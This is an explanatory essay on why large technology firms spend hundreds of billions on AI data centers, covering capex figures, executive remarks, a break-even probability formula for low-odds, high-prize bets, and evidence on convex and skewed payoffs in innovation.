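# Winner-take-all payoffs and heavy AI investment under low chances of success

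## The spending, the claim and the inference in dispute

A winner-take-all payoff is a reward that goes entirely or almost entirely to whoever comes first. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the idea bears on why a handful of American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, and on what outsiders can infer from that spending. One answer is that the companies expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The companies more often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, or of superintelligence, AI that outperforms them. Another answer is that a company may think such AI is unlikely and still have good reason to invest in pursuing it, because leading in it would be worth so much.

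### What the companies spend

Capital expenditure (capex) is what a company spends on assets it will use for years, here mainly data centers, their chips and the power to run them. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the filings of the five firms that build most of this infrastructure: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta (Facebook's parent) and Oracle. Their combined capex was $155 billion in 2022 and about the same in 2023, then $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025.

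Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. The flat spending of the first two years also paid for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, and Amazon's budget for 2026 still includes robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. But Amazon (2026) attributes the latest increase in its purchases of property and equipment primarily to AI.

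The capital spending figures for 2026 are guidance, the forecasts that companies give their investors. In his blog post *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the October guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, leaving out Oracle, and got $720 to $740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in January. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October range. In *Fortune*, Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) confirms the Amazon and Microsoft figures, and Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) confirms Meta's.

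The table compares that guidance with earlier spending, in billions of dollars. The columns up to 2025 come from Wachter and Wachter, and the last column comes from Fitzgerald.

| Firm | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 guidance (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
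| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | not included |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 720–740 (four firms) |

Wachter and Wachter put Oracle's 2026 spending at $65 billion. Adding that to the October guidance for the other four companies gives a total of roughly $785 to $805 billion.

These totals don't match others in the press, partly because firms define capex differently. Some count finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases), while others leave them out. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* counts cash spending plus new finance leases for the same five firms and puts the 2025 total at nearly $500 billion, over $100 billion more than the table shows. Reporting periods also differ. Microsoft's 2025 column ends in June 2025, while its guidance covers the calendar year 2026, so the two periods end eighteen months apart. These differences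 affect growth rates as well. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four firms will spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as two years earlier, while the table's figures imply more than three times. The discrepancies hardly matter for the argument about beliefs, since spending has multiplied by every measure.

Nobody has firm numbers for spending in 2027. No company had filed formal guidance for that year when Wachter and Wachter wrote in June 2026, and in October the companies described their plans only in general terms. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Outsiders have made their own estimates.

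- Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars likely for the four firms.
- Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for the five, working up from contracts, leases and revenue targets that the firms have disclosed.
- Gerut cites an expected $1.2 trillion for "tech infrastructure" from S&P Global's Visible Alpha, without a list of firms. The same series has $404 billion for 2025 and $790 billion for 2026.
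- S&P's rating arm expects more than $1.3 trillion from six firms, the five plus SpaceX, according to a Chinese-language news item, 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

Wachter and Wachter forecast in June that the firms would spend $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4% of American GDP, up from 0.6% in 2022. The ratio is rough, because the firms also build abroad. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. The spending is also large relative to the firms' own cash. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year before. Alphabet and Meta also had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Over twelve months the four firms together still had positive free cash flow of $62 billion by Fitzgerald's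 count, down from $209 billion a year earlier, but S&P expects its six firms to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only in 2029. The companies could once pay for their data centers out of spare cash but are now close to being unable to, which makes their reasons for spending more interesting than they were in 2022.

### What the executives say

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, gave the best-known defense of the spending in July 2024, when the sums were a fraction of today's. He told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", and that if Alphabet overbuilt, the infrastructure would still be widely useful to it. In the same week, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said there was a "meaningful chance" that many companies were building too much, NBC DFW reported. But he called their decision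 rational, because a company that fell behind would be "out of position" for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

In a September 2025 podcast interview covered by Lazarus (2025) in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, Zuckerberg said Meta might end up "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars". He said that would be very unfortunate, but he thought the risk was "higher on the other side". If superintelligence is possible in three years and a company has built as if it were five years away, he argued, the company will miss its place in what he expects to be the most valuable technology in history. He also granted that the buildout could end in a collapse, as the railroad and dot-com booms did, and that Meta would survive if AI disappointed.

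In late 2026, executives justified the spending differently. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and that "We can fund this plan". He forecast that sales at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, would grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the call, reports that Jassy also said Amazon had to invest to keep its lead, echoing the older argument. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, cited customer demand, saying, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Fitzgerald, who tracks such statements, counted no mention of superintelligence by Amazon or Alphabet that quarter.

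So present demand explains some of the spending, perhaps much of it. Not everyone in the industry accepts the argument based on unequal risks, either. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has argued for restraint.

None of these executives stated a probability. Their claim that building too little would cost more than building too much is a comparison of two losses, and someone could make it whether they gave superintelligence a 5% chance or an 80% chance. Pichai's remark could be true even without superintelligence, since a large but ordinary market for AI services would be enough. The executives were also defending their budgets to shareholders, so they had good reason to make the spending sound prudent. Their remarks are therefore weak evidence of what the firms believe. The argument itself deserves more attention, because anyone can check the reasoning without knowing what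 Pichai or Zuckerberg privately think.

### The two claims

Spelled out in general form, the argument makes two claims.

The first is that **a small chance of a huge prize can justify the spending**. The prize is the present value to a firm of leading in transformative AI, minus what the firm would otherwise earn. The success probability is the firm's estimate of the chance that transformative AI will arrive in time for the investment to pay off. If the prize is big enough, a firm can think success is unlikely and still expect to make money on average by spending.

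The second claim is that heavy spending is weak evidence that the spenders think success is likely. If a firm that gives transformative AI a 5% chance might build the same data centers as one that gives it 60%, an observer cannot tell the two firms apart from their data centers.

The first claim does not establish the second, and the step between them usually gets too little support. Suppose a doubtful firm could justify spending $200 billion a year, but in practice doubtful firms spend $50 billion and only convinced ones spend $200 billion. The first claim is then true and the second is false, because a firm's belief can be inferred from its budget. The second claim can also be true when the first is false. Perhaps no sensible calculation supports the spending at low odds, and boards approve it because they fear their rivals or because cloud customers are queuing up. Capex would then be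 a poor guide to belief. Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, read the 2024 remarks in roughly this way, as confirmation that game theory and fear of missing out, rather than revenue, were driving the spending.

Some economists infer firms' beliefs from their spending. Wachter and Wachter assume that the firms maximize their value, then work backward from the investment figures to the productivity boom that would make such investment worthwhile. They call this a revealed preference argument. Most of the dispute involves that term and two others, expected value and present value, and the example of a lottery ticket can explain all three.

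### What a lottery ticket shows

Suppose a ticket costs $1 and gives one chance in 200 million of winning $300 million, with no smaller prizes and no tax. The *expected value* of a gamble is its average payoff, found by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. Here it is $300 million divided by 200 million, or $1.50. Someone who bought an enormous number of these tickets in separate draws would collect about $1.50 for every dollar spent, but someone who buys only one will almost certainly get nothing. The first claim relies only on the fact that a gamble can be a good buy even though it will probably lose.

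Now suppose the lottery pays the jackpot in thirty yearly instalments of $10 million, starting a year from now. Money in hand is worth more than the same amount received later because it can earn a return in the meantime. The *present value* of a future payment is the sum that would grow into it by the due date. At a return of 5% a year, a payment of $10 million due in *t* years has a present value of $10 million / 1.05^*t*, and the thirty instalments together come to about $154 million. The ticket's expected value drops to 77 cents, so it is now worth less than its price, even though the odds and the headline jackpot are unchanged.

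Delay also reduces the value of the prize in AI. If a firm's investors require a 10% annual return, a dollar of profit ten years away is worth about 39 cents to them today.

*Revealed preference* is the practice of inferring what people believe or want from what they choose. If a woman buys a $1 lottery ticket, we can infer that she preferred the ticket to the dollar, but not that she expects to win. If she cares only about her average financial return and values the jackpot at $154 million, she must put her chance of winning at one in 154 million or better. That minimum is very low, and it depends on the assumption about her motives. She may enjoy the draw, or she may have joined an office pool because she couldn't bear to be the only one left out if her colleagues won. In either case, an observer can infer almost nothing from the purchase about the odds she has in mind.

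If she had instead paid $1 million for a single ticket to the same jackpot, the floor would be one in 154, and her friends might reasonably wonder whether she knew something they didn't. The inference depends on the price relative to the prize. Outsiders know roughly what the technology companies are spending, subject to differences in accounting, but the prize does not appear in any filing. The larger an observer assumes it to be, the lower the floor.

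The amount to compare with the prize is what a firm stands to lose, which is less than its capex. Unlike a losing lottery ticket, a data center built for a superintelligence that never comes still has value, because it can run email, search and ordinary AI services for paying customers. Pichai made this point in 2024, when he said the infrastructure would be useful regardless. The size of the loss depends on how much of the outlay that business would recover.

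## The break-even probability

The argument that a small chance can justify a huge outlay has four premises.

1. The prize is very large.
2. Spending buys a real chance of winning it.
3. The most a firm can lose is its outlay, less whatever part it recovers.
4. The firm should choose the option with the highest expected value.

Together they imply that a firm should spend whenever its success probability is above a certain level, the *break-even probability*. Calculating that level is simple arithmetic, but some of its inputs are better supported by evidence than others.

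### The evidence for the premises

Most estimates of the prize come from people with money in AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, expects AI-related industries to replace about 20% of world GDP by 2040 and thinks this will take almost $5 trillion of investment a year. He had earlier defended a $9 trillion bill by saying that superintelligence could bring in as much every year, according to Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in 'Super-AI' isn't that much, says SoftBank CEO*. That comparison leaves out the chance that superintelligence never comes and the chance that someone else earns the money. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said in an interview quoted by Big Think that the founders who control these companies believe winning is worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars, though he allowed that people could debate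 whether that belief is ridiculous.

A more useful yardstick is total wages, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put at roughly $50 trillion a year when he interviewed Amodei in February 2026. If one firm made a profit equal to 2% of that, or $1 trillion, every year indefinitely, investors who require a 10% return would value that stream at $10 trillion. There is serious doubt that any firm could win and keep so large a profit, but the $10 trillion figure at least follows from stated assumptions.

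There is better evidence that spending gives a firm a chance of leading. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to the computing power used to train it, its release date and its developer. They found that computing power accounted for 80–90% of performance among the top models, and concluded that no firm is likely to stay in front without superior access to computing power.

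Their results also show diminishing returns. Ten times the computing power multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would score about 69% with ten times as much and about 83% with a hundred times as much. Spending also leaves much unexplained. After adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their computing power as models at the 10th. The study suggests that a firm can hardly lead without spending heavily, but it measured test scores, so it doesn't show what chance of winning a prize worth trillions a given sum buys.

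The fullest statement from an executive on why the loss would be limited came on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence took longer than hoped, Meta would use the spare capacity for its advertising and recommendation systems, which he described as short of computing power. It could also sell some to outside companies, which were asking for it almost every week. In the "very worst case", Meta would have built a couple of years too early and would take "some loss and depreciation" until it needed the buildings. As a rough illustration, equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year would lose 44% in two idle years.

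A firm that had to sell would do worse. Kermani and Ma, in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, gathered appraisals from American bankruptcy filings between 2000 and 2018. In the average industry, plant and equipment would fetch 35% of its book value after depreciation. The figure ranged from over 60% in transportation services to under 10% in personal services. It was lower for assets that are hard to move, custom-built or quick to wear out. Data centers can't move and their chips age fast, though the chips are fairly standard. Kermani and Ma also found that assets fetch less when their industry is doing badly, and if AI disappointed, most of the likely buyers would be hit at once. A recovery rate of 40% falls between a forced sale and Zuckerberg's worst case, but is closer to the forced sale.

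Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, objects to the cap on losses for another reason. Standard models of investment races assume that a firm can lose no more than it put in, but a race to AGI might end in a catastrophe for everybody. This possibility need not raise the break-even probability. If the catastrophe is just as likely when a rival builds the system, a firm can't reduce the risk by holding back, so the risk doesn't affect its choice between spending and not spending. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". It requires that one firm's restraint leave the danger unchanged, which is hard to believe if racing makes developers careless.

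Maximizing expected value is a sensible rule when the firm can afford to lose the bet, but much less obviously sensible when losing could bankrupt it.

### The formula and an example

Call the outlay *C* and the fraction the firm recovers *s*. Call the success probability *p* and the prize *W*. One more quantity is necessary, the *win share* *q*, which is the firm's chance of taking the prize if transformative AI arrives. The firm pays *C*, gets *sC* back whatever happens, and collects *W* with probability *p* × *q*. So:

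Expected value = *pqW* + *sC* − *C*

The firm breaks even when this equals zero. Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

*p* = *C*(1 − *s*) / (*qW*)

The numerator is the part of the investment the firm won't recover. The denominator is the expected value to the firm if transformative AI arrives, before the winner is known.

Suppose a firm spends $150 billion, recovers 40% of it, and is one of five equal contenders, with a win share of 20%, for a $10 trillion prize. The outlay is about three quarters of Alphabet's October guidance, because about three quarters of the five big spenders' 2026 capex goes to AI, according to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026). *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) instead counts all of Google's planned capex as AI spending, and its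 figure from early in the year was $185 billion, against a 2025 cash flow of $165 billion.

The firm then stands to lose $90 billion. If transformative AI arrives, a one-in-five chance at $10 trillion is worth $2 trillion on average. Dividing $90 billion by $2 trillion gives a break-even probability of 4.5%. A firm that gave transformative AI a 5% chance would make a profit on average, even though it would have only a 1% chance of winning the prize.

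With no salvage, the threshold rises to 7.5%. With 40% salvage and a prize of $50 trillion, it falls to 0.9%.

Doubling the outlay doubles the threshold, and doubling either the win share or the prize halves it. In that sense the three matter equally, but they are not equally well known. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as in the example. The high outlay is all of Amazon's 2026 guidance, including robots and satellites, and the low one is three quarters of $700 billion split evenly among five firms. The other ranges are only illustrative.

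| Input | Example | Unfavorable value | Break-even probability | Favorable value | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlay | $150 billion | $220 billion | 6.6% | $105 billion | 3.2% |
| Fraction recovered | 40% | 0% | 7.5% | 80% | 1.5% |
| Win share | 20% | 5% | 18% | 33% | 2.7% |
| Prize | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | 45% | $50 trillion | 0.9% |

The size of the prize affects the break-even probability most, changing it by a factor of fifty, and is also the input with the least evidence behind it. If the $10 trillion prize is ten years away, it is worth about $3.9 trillion today at a 10% required return, which raises the break-even probability from 4.5% to nearly 12%.

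The salvage fraction, *s*, has a smaller range, but it reaches 100% if ordinary customers would repay the whole outlay. The break-even probability is then zero, and the data center is a good investment even for someone who thinks transformative AI will never arrive. Jassy and Hood made roughly this case in late 2026 when they defended their budgets by pointing to customer demand.

The example compares one year's capex with the entire prize, which makes the bet look much better than it is. A single year's spending probably doesn't buy a 20% chance of winning. If the firm has to spend $150 billion a year for five years to keep that chance, the cost after salvage is $450 billion and the break-even probability is 22.5%, ignoring discounting. A firm that could stop early if its prospects worsened would have a lower threshold.

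### The whole outlay and the last dollar

The calculation so far treats the $150 billion as an all-or-nothing decision, but companies seldom face that choice. They already have an AI program, and at budget time they decide whether to expand it.

Suppose the first $100 billion would give the firm an 18% win share, and the last $50 billion would raise it to 20%. After salvage, the last $50 billion costs $30 billion, and the two percentage points it adds are worth $200 billion if transformative AI arrives. This last investment therefore breaks even at a probability of 15%, although the whole outlay breaks even at 4.5%.

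For a firm whose success probability is 10%, spending all $150 billion has an expected value of plus $110 billion, while spending only $100 billion has an expected value of plus $120 billion. The last $50 billion therefore loses $10 billion on average. The full plan still looks excellent because the good return on the first $100 billion outweighs this loss.

In general, the firm should keep adding dollars until the next one just pays for itself:

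*p* × *q*′(*C*) × *W* = 1 − *s*

Here *q*′(*C*) is the increase in the win share from one more dollar, and the right-hand side is the part of that dollar the firm doesn't recover. The last dollar therefore breaks even at *p* = (1 − *s*) / (*q*′(*C*)*W*). The formula for the whole outlay replaces *q*′(*C*) with the average win share per dollar, *q*/*C*. When returns diminish, the last dollar adds less to the win share than the average dollar does, so it needs a higher probability to break even. The reverse can happen if a firm has no chance below some minimum scale, because the dollars that carry it past that scale are worth far more than the earlier ones.

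The salvage fraction should also be the share the firm would recover from the last dollar it invests. The final data center may be the hardest to fill with ordinary work. If the firm would recover only 20% of the last $50 billion, the break-even probability for that $50 billion is 20%.

In their interview, Patel asked Amodei why he wasn't buying far more computing power if he expected AI of Nobel Prize caliber within a few years. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year would gain much over $300 billion. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," Patel said. Amodei conceded some gain, but weighed it against the risk of bankruptcy. Patel's answer is partly right, because how much a dollar adds to a firm's win share depends on what its rivals spend. Later, Amodei described a hypothetical firm that buys $100 billion of computing power a year and uses half of it for training.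 He said another $20 billion of training would be worth much less per dollar, because returns follow the logarithm of spending.

If the win share follows the same pattern, each doubling of the outlay adds the same number of percentage points. The next dollar then adds half as much to the win share at $300 billion as at $150 billion, so its break-even probability is twice as high. A firm whose last dollar breaks even at 15% when it spends $150 billion would need 30% at $300 billion and 60% at $600 billion. This weakens the claim that heavy spending is weak evidence of what a firm believes. The whole program can have a low break-even probability while its most recent expansion has a high one, and people are usually trying to explain that expansion.

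Public defenses of the spending tend to compare having a place in the most important technology of the age with having none. That comparison supports having a serious AI program, but a board can't use it to decide whether to add another $50 billion to one. By its October 2025 call, Meta already had such a program and was deciding how much more to spend in 2026. Zuckerberg's argument that the existing business could profitably use much more computing power than it was getting does fit that decision. But it is a claim about salvage, and if it holds for the last dollar, Meta doesn't need superintelligence to justify spending it.

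### An estimate that multiplies the steps

The formula gives the probability a firm needs. The blog post *Will all this AI investment pay off?* has an estimate of the probability an investor actually gets. Its author takes the position of someone choosing one AI company to back, and multiplies five guesses:

- a 70% chance that today's companies build AGI by 2040
- a 20% chance of picking the winner from five leading labs
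- an 80% chance that AGI doesn't cause human extinction
- a 90% chance that money still exists afterward
- a 20% chance that the winner's investors may keep enough of the gains.

The product is 2%.

The author calls these estimates guesswork, and some are shakier than others. The 70% is a guess at the chance that AGI arrives by 2040, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a company that doesn't exist yet gets there first. The 20% chance of picking the winner is just one divided by five.

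Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but the author mostly estimates them one at a time. The last three steps clearly overlap, because investors can keep their gains only if people and money both survive. If the final 20% is an overall guess at the chance of that outcome, it already accounts for the 80% and the 90%, and the product should be 2.8%. Other connections between the steps could lower the figure. For example, a lab that took the entire prize would be a more tempting target for governments than several labs that shared it.

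The final guess also depends on the size of the prize. The author considers an AGI worth a quadrillion dollars, and doubts that any government would let one company's shareholders keep more than 99% of the world's wealth. It is much easier to imagine them keeping $10 trillion, a hundredth of that sum. A smaller prize is therefore more likely to be collected, and it would be a mistake to combine the largest imaginable *W* with the odds of collecting a modest one.

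The 2% estimate already includes the chance of winning, so it should be compared with *p* × *q*, and it exceeds the 0.9% required in the worked example. Without the guess about picking the winner, the other four guesses multiply to about 10%. That is above the 4.5% needed to justify the whole $150 billion but below the 15% needed to justify the last $50 billion. On these guesses and a $10 trillion prize, the firm should spend only $100 billion.

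The post's own conclusion is more hesitant. If AGI is worth orders of magnitude more than world GDP, the bet has a positive expected value. But the post then asks how much of your own money you would put on a 2% chance that might not pay out for years or decades, and whether you would hold on when research seemed to slow down. It doesn't resolve these doubts about maximizing expected value.

### Sure of AGI, unsure of winning

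Only one of the five guesses concerns whether AGI arrives in time. Raising that guess from 70% to 100% would increase the product from 2% to only 2.9%. Nearly all of the pessimism comes from the guesses about who wins and how much the winner keeps.

A "low chance of success" can therefore mean that a firm doubts either the technology or its own chances of winning. Amodei is confident about the technology, and told Patel that he was 95% to 99% sure of getting what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. But he expects AI to end up with three or four main players, as cloud computing has, rather than a monopoly. He also said the money might lag the technology by one year to, at most, five. That lag lowers *p*, the chance that transformative AI comes in time for a particular investment to pay. Someone can be nearly certain of AGI within a decade and still give a much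 lower *p* to a data center that has to pay for itself by 2028.

A firm can raise its chance of winning by outbuilding its rivals, but its own spending probably has little effect on whether transformative AI arrives in time, even if the whole industry's spending does affect that.

The probability that transformative AI succeeds and a firm's win share, its chance of being the winner if it does, are hard to tell apart from outside because only their product enters the expected value. In the worked example, the $150 billion investment breaks even when the two multiply to 0.9%. A firm with a 20% win share needs a success probability of 4.5%, while a firm with a 2% win share needs 45%. A firm that is 95% sure of transformative AI needs a win share of slightly less than 1%.

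## Convex, skewed and winner-take-all payoffs

The break-even formula treats the prize as a single amount that a firm either wins or doesn't. People who discuss the AI bet more often describe the shape of its payoffs, calling it convex, lottery-like or winner-take-all. These terms mean different things and have different implications for how much a firm should pay, although people use them almost interchangeably.

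### Three shapes

A payoff is *convex* in some underlying quantity if it rises ever faster as the quantity grows. Suppose a developer's revenue, in millions of dollars, is the square of its model's score on some test. A score of 10 earns $100 million, 20 earns $400 million and 30 earns $900 million. A developer with even odds of scoring 10 or 30 has an expected revenue of $500 million, which is $100 million more than a developer certain to score 20, even though the average score is the same. The uncertainty raises expected revenue because scoring ten points above 20 adds $500 million, while scoring ten points below it subtracts only $300 million.

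*Skew* describes the spread of outcomes, whatever produces it. A bet has positive skew if it usually ends in a small loss and rarely in an enormous gain. The developer's gamble has no skew, since its two results are equally likely and equally far from the average. Oil drilling can be heavily skewed without being convex. Most wells are dry and a few tap huge fields, but revenue is proportional to the barrels found. Skew doesn't make a bet good. The lottery ticket that pays its jackpot at once is worth $1.50 and the one that pays over thirty years is worth 77 cents, though both are equally skewed.

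A *winner-take-all* payoff depends on rank. *Winner-Take-All Markets* describes rewards that "depend more on rank order than productivity". The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* discusses a milder version, described by the economist Sherwin Rosen in 1981, in which first-rank performers earn far more than second-rank ones, although most consumers would notice only minor differences between them. In one year U2 earned $69 million and Aerosmith $25 million, whereas Aerosmith would have earned nothing under a strict winner-take-all rule.

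Rewarding rank doesn't always produce a skewed payoff. If two equal rivals compete for one prize, each has a 50% chance of winning, so the gamble is symmetric. With five equal rivals, each has a 20% chance, and the gamble is skewed.

A winner-take-all payoff is also not convex everywhere, so uncertainty about its own results helps a firm that is behind but hurts the leader. Suppose a rival's system scores 100 and the higher score takes a $10 trillion prize. A firm certain to score 95 gets nothing, so it would prefer even odds of scoring 85 or 105, which are worth $5 trillion on average. A firm certain to score 105 already has the prize, and even odds of scoring 95 or 115 would halve its expected winnings to $5 trillion.

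### A straight line in the probability

The expected value of pursuing a prize rises linearly with the probability of success, whatever the shape of the prize, so "convex" can't mean convex in probability. In the worked example, a firm with a 20% win share of $10 trillion gains $20 billion of expected value for each percentage point of success probability, whether that probability rises from 4% to 5% or from 60% to 61%.

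Doubt about the probability therefore adds nothing to the value of the bet. A firm might think the chance of transformative AI is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. At 1% the $150 billion outlay loses $70 billion on average, and at 9% it makes $90 billion. The average of the two is a gain of $10 billion, the same as for a firm that is sure the chance is 5%.

Uncertainty about the chance of success is valuable only if the firm can learn the true chance before it spends. It would then invest if the chance were 9% and not invest if it were 1%, for an average gain of $45 billion. Models of investment ahead of a possible boom include a similar option value, but it comes from being able to decide later.

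### Jensen's inequality and the price of a share

The best-developed argument that uncertainty raises value is about share prices. If a company's dividend grows at a steady rate *g* forever and its investors require a return of *r*, the price of a share is the next dividend divided by (*r* − *g*). With a required return of 10% and growth known to be 5%, the price is 20 times the next dividend.

Now suppose investors think growth will be either 2% or 8%, with even odds. The share is worth 12.5 times the dividend in the slow case and 50 times in the fast one, an average of 31.25. Mean growth is still 5%, but the price is 56% higher. This is an instance of *Jensen's inequality*. When a payoff is convex in an uncertain quantity, the average payoff exceeds the payoff at the average quantity.

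Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, used this argument to question whether investors had overpriced technology shares before the crash of 2000. Their opening example is a share that sells for 50 times its dividend when investors require a 20% annual return. If growth were known, it would have to be 18% a year to justify the price. If investors instead think growth could fall anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough. Someone who ignored the uncertainty would greatly overestimate the growth these investors expect.

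Such a price can depend heavily on extreme cases. In the example, the fastest growth rate is 19.99%, just below the 20% at which the formula gives an infinite price, and the fastest tenth of the range of growth rates accounts for about two thirds of the share's value.

In their full model, competition arrives at a random time and ends any unusual profits, so growth doesn't have to last forever. For the Nasdaq as a whole, this takes 20 years on average. The model also uses the market-to-book ratio (the market value of a firm's shares divided by their value in its accounts) instead of dividends, which many technology firms didn't pay. The Nasdaq's ratio was 8.55 on March 10, 2000, the day the index peaked.

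In one of several cases, Pástor and Veronesi assumed that Nasdaq firms would earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than older firms, and that investors wanted 3% a year more from shares in general than from safe assets. Without uncertainty, the model gives a ratio of 4.87. Uncertainty about the extra profitability, with a standard deviation of 3.38 points, raises it to the actual 8.55.

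Enough uncertainty could justify almost any price, so they checked the figure of 3.38 points against the volatility of share prices, which should rise with uncertainty. The figure implies an annual volatility of about 47%, while the model without uncertainty gives only 25%. The Nasdaq's actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over the year. I find this the most persuasive part of the paper, because the same amount of uncertainty accounts for both the prices and their volatility.

 

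In the model, convexity turns symmetric uncertainty about a company's profitability into very skewed uncertainty about its future size. Yahoo's price made sense if the company had a 1 in 152 chance of matching the profitability Microsoft had achieved over the previous twelve years. Amazon's price was harder to justify, and required average profitability about 10 percentage points above that of older firms. Even with that profitability, Amazon's book value after fifteen years was below its 1999 level in the median forecast, while in the best 1% of cases it grew almost ninefold or more.

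Pástor and Veronesi didn't claim that investors in 2000 were fully rational, only that the prices don't prove otherwise.

### Objections to the convexity argument

*Uncertainty and Valuations* (Cremers and Yan, 2016) looks for the effect in the bond market. If a company turns out to be the next Google, its shareholders collect the gains, while its bondholders only get their money back. If it fails, both lose money. Uncertainty about growth should therefore raise share prices and lower bond prices, whereas optimism about growth should raise both.

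Cremers and Yan tested whether uncertainty went with higher share valuations and cheaper bonds. They tried eight measures of uncertainty on American data from 1994 to 2006, and the measures generally failed one half of the test or the other. Young companies, which investors knew less about, did have higher share valuations, but their bonds were also more expensive, or no different in price once Cremers and Yan added enough controls. Disagreement among analysts went with cheaper bonds, as predicted, but also with cheaper shares. Cremers and Yan also pointed out that investors who judge a gamble by its worst case would pay less for an uncertain company.

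In a reply, Pástor and Veronesi (2016) disputed that this was a proper test of their idea, but agreed that economists need to think harder about how to measure uncertainty. The inequality itself is a theorem, but economists have not settled how much of any real share price it explains.

Another dispute is about why technology shares boom and then fall. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argued that investors can at first easily diversify away a new technology's risks. As the whole economy prepares to adopt the technology, nobody can avoid those risks, and investors mark the shares down. They found patterns consistent with this in American railroads before the Civil War and in the Internet boom. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) drew on this work to predict that AI companies' valuation ratios will fall as AI's economic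 importance becomes clearer.

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) reran the 2009 model and found that, with its standard settings, prices boom and fall only if the economy must decide on adoption at a preset date. If the economy can choose when to adopt, prices rise throughout. The paper also found that dot-com prices fell along with profits, whereas under the 2009 explanation prices should fall as profits rise. AI companies' stock prices and profits rose together through the end of 2025. None of this counts against the convexity argument, which Gutierrez and Ready treat as a separate mechanism.

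Convexity affects how much a firm should spend by raising the expected value of the prize. The $10 trillion prize in the worked example was the value of $1 trillion in profit a year with no growth. If that profit grew by 2.5% a year, the prize would be worth $13.3 trillion and the break-even probability would fall from 4.5% to about 3.4%. An even chance of no growth or 5% growth has the same average growth rate, but it raises the expected prize to $15 trillion and lowers the break-even probability to 3%. This further drop, which comes from convexity, is smaller than the drop from growth itself.

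The effect also shrinks when investors demand high returns, because it depends on profits in the distant future. In one of Pástor and Veronesi's comparisons, uncertainty raised the market-to-book ratio by 41% when shares had to return 1% more than safe assets, and by only 8% when they had to return 8% more.

### How skewed innovation is

The evidence on skew is much firmer. In *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) compiled eight datasets on patents, startups and drugs and calculated how much of the total value in each came from the most valuable tenth.

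| Sample | Number of cases | Share of value in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% |
| American inventions patented in Germany | 222 | 81–85% |
| Harvard patent licenses | 118 | 84% |
| Patent licenses at six universities, by year | 350–466 | 91.5–93% |
| Startups, Venture Economics sample | 383 | 62% |
| Startups, Horsley Keogh sample | 670 | 59% |
| Technology companies newly on the stock market | 110 | 62% |
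| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% |
| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% |

The two rows of drugs come from one data set. Several of the samples leave out early failures. The German sample includes only patents whose owners paid to renew them for the full term, and the drug data include only drugs that reached the market. Counting every abandoned project would make the distributions even more lopsided.

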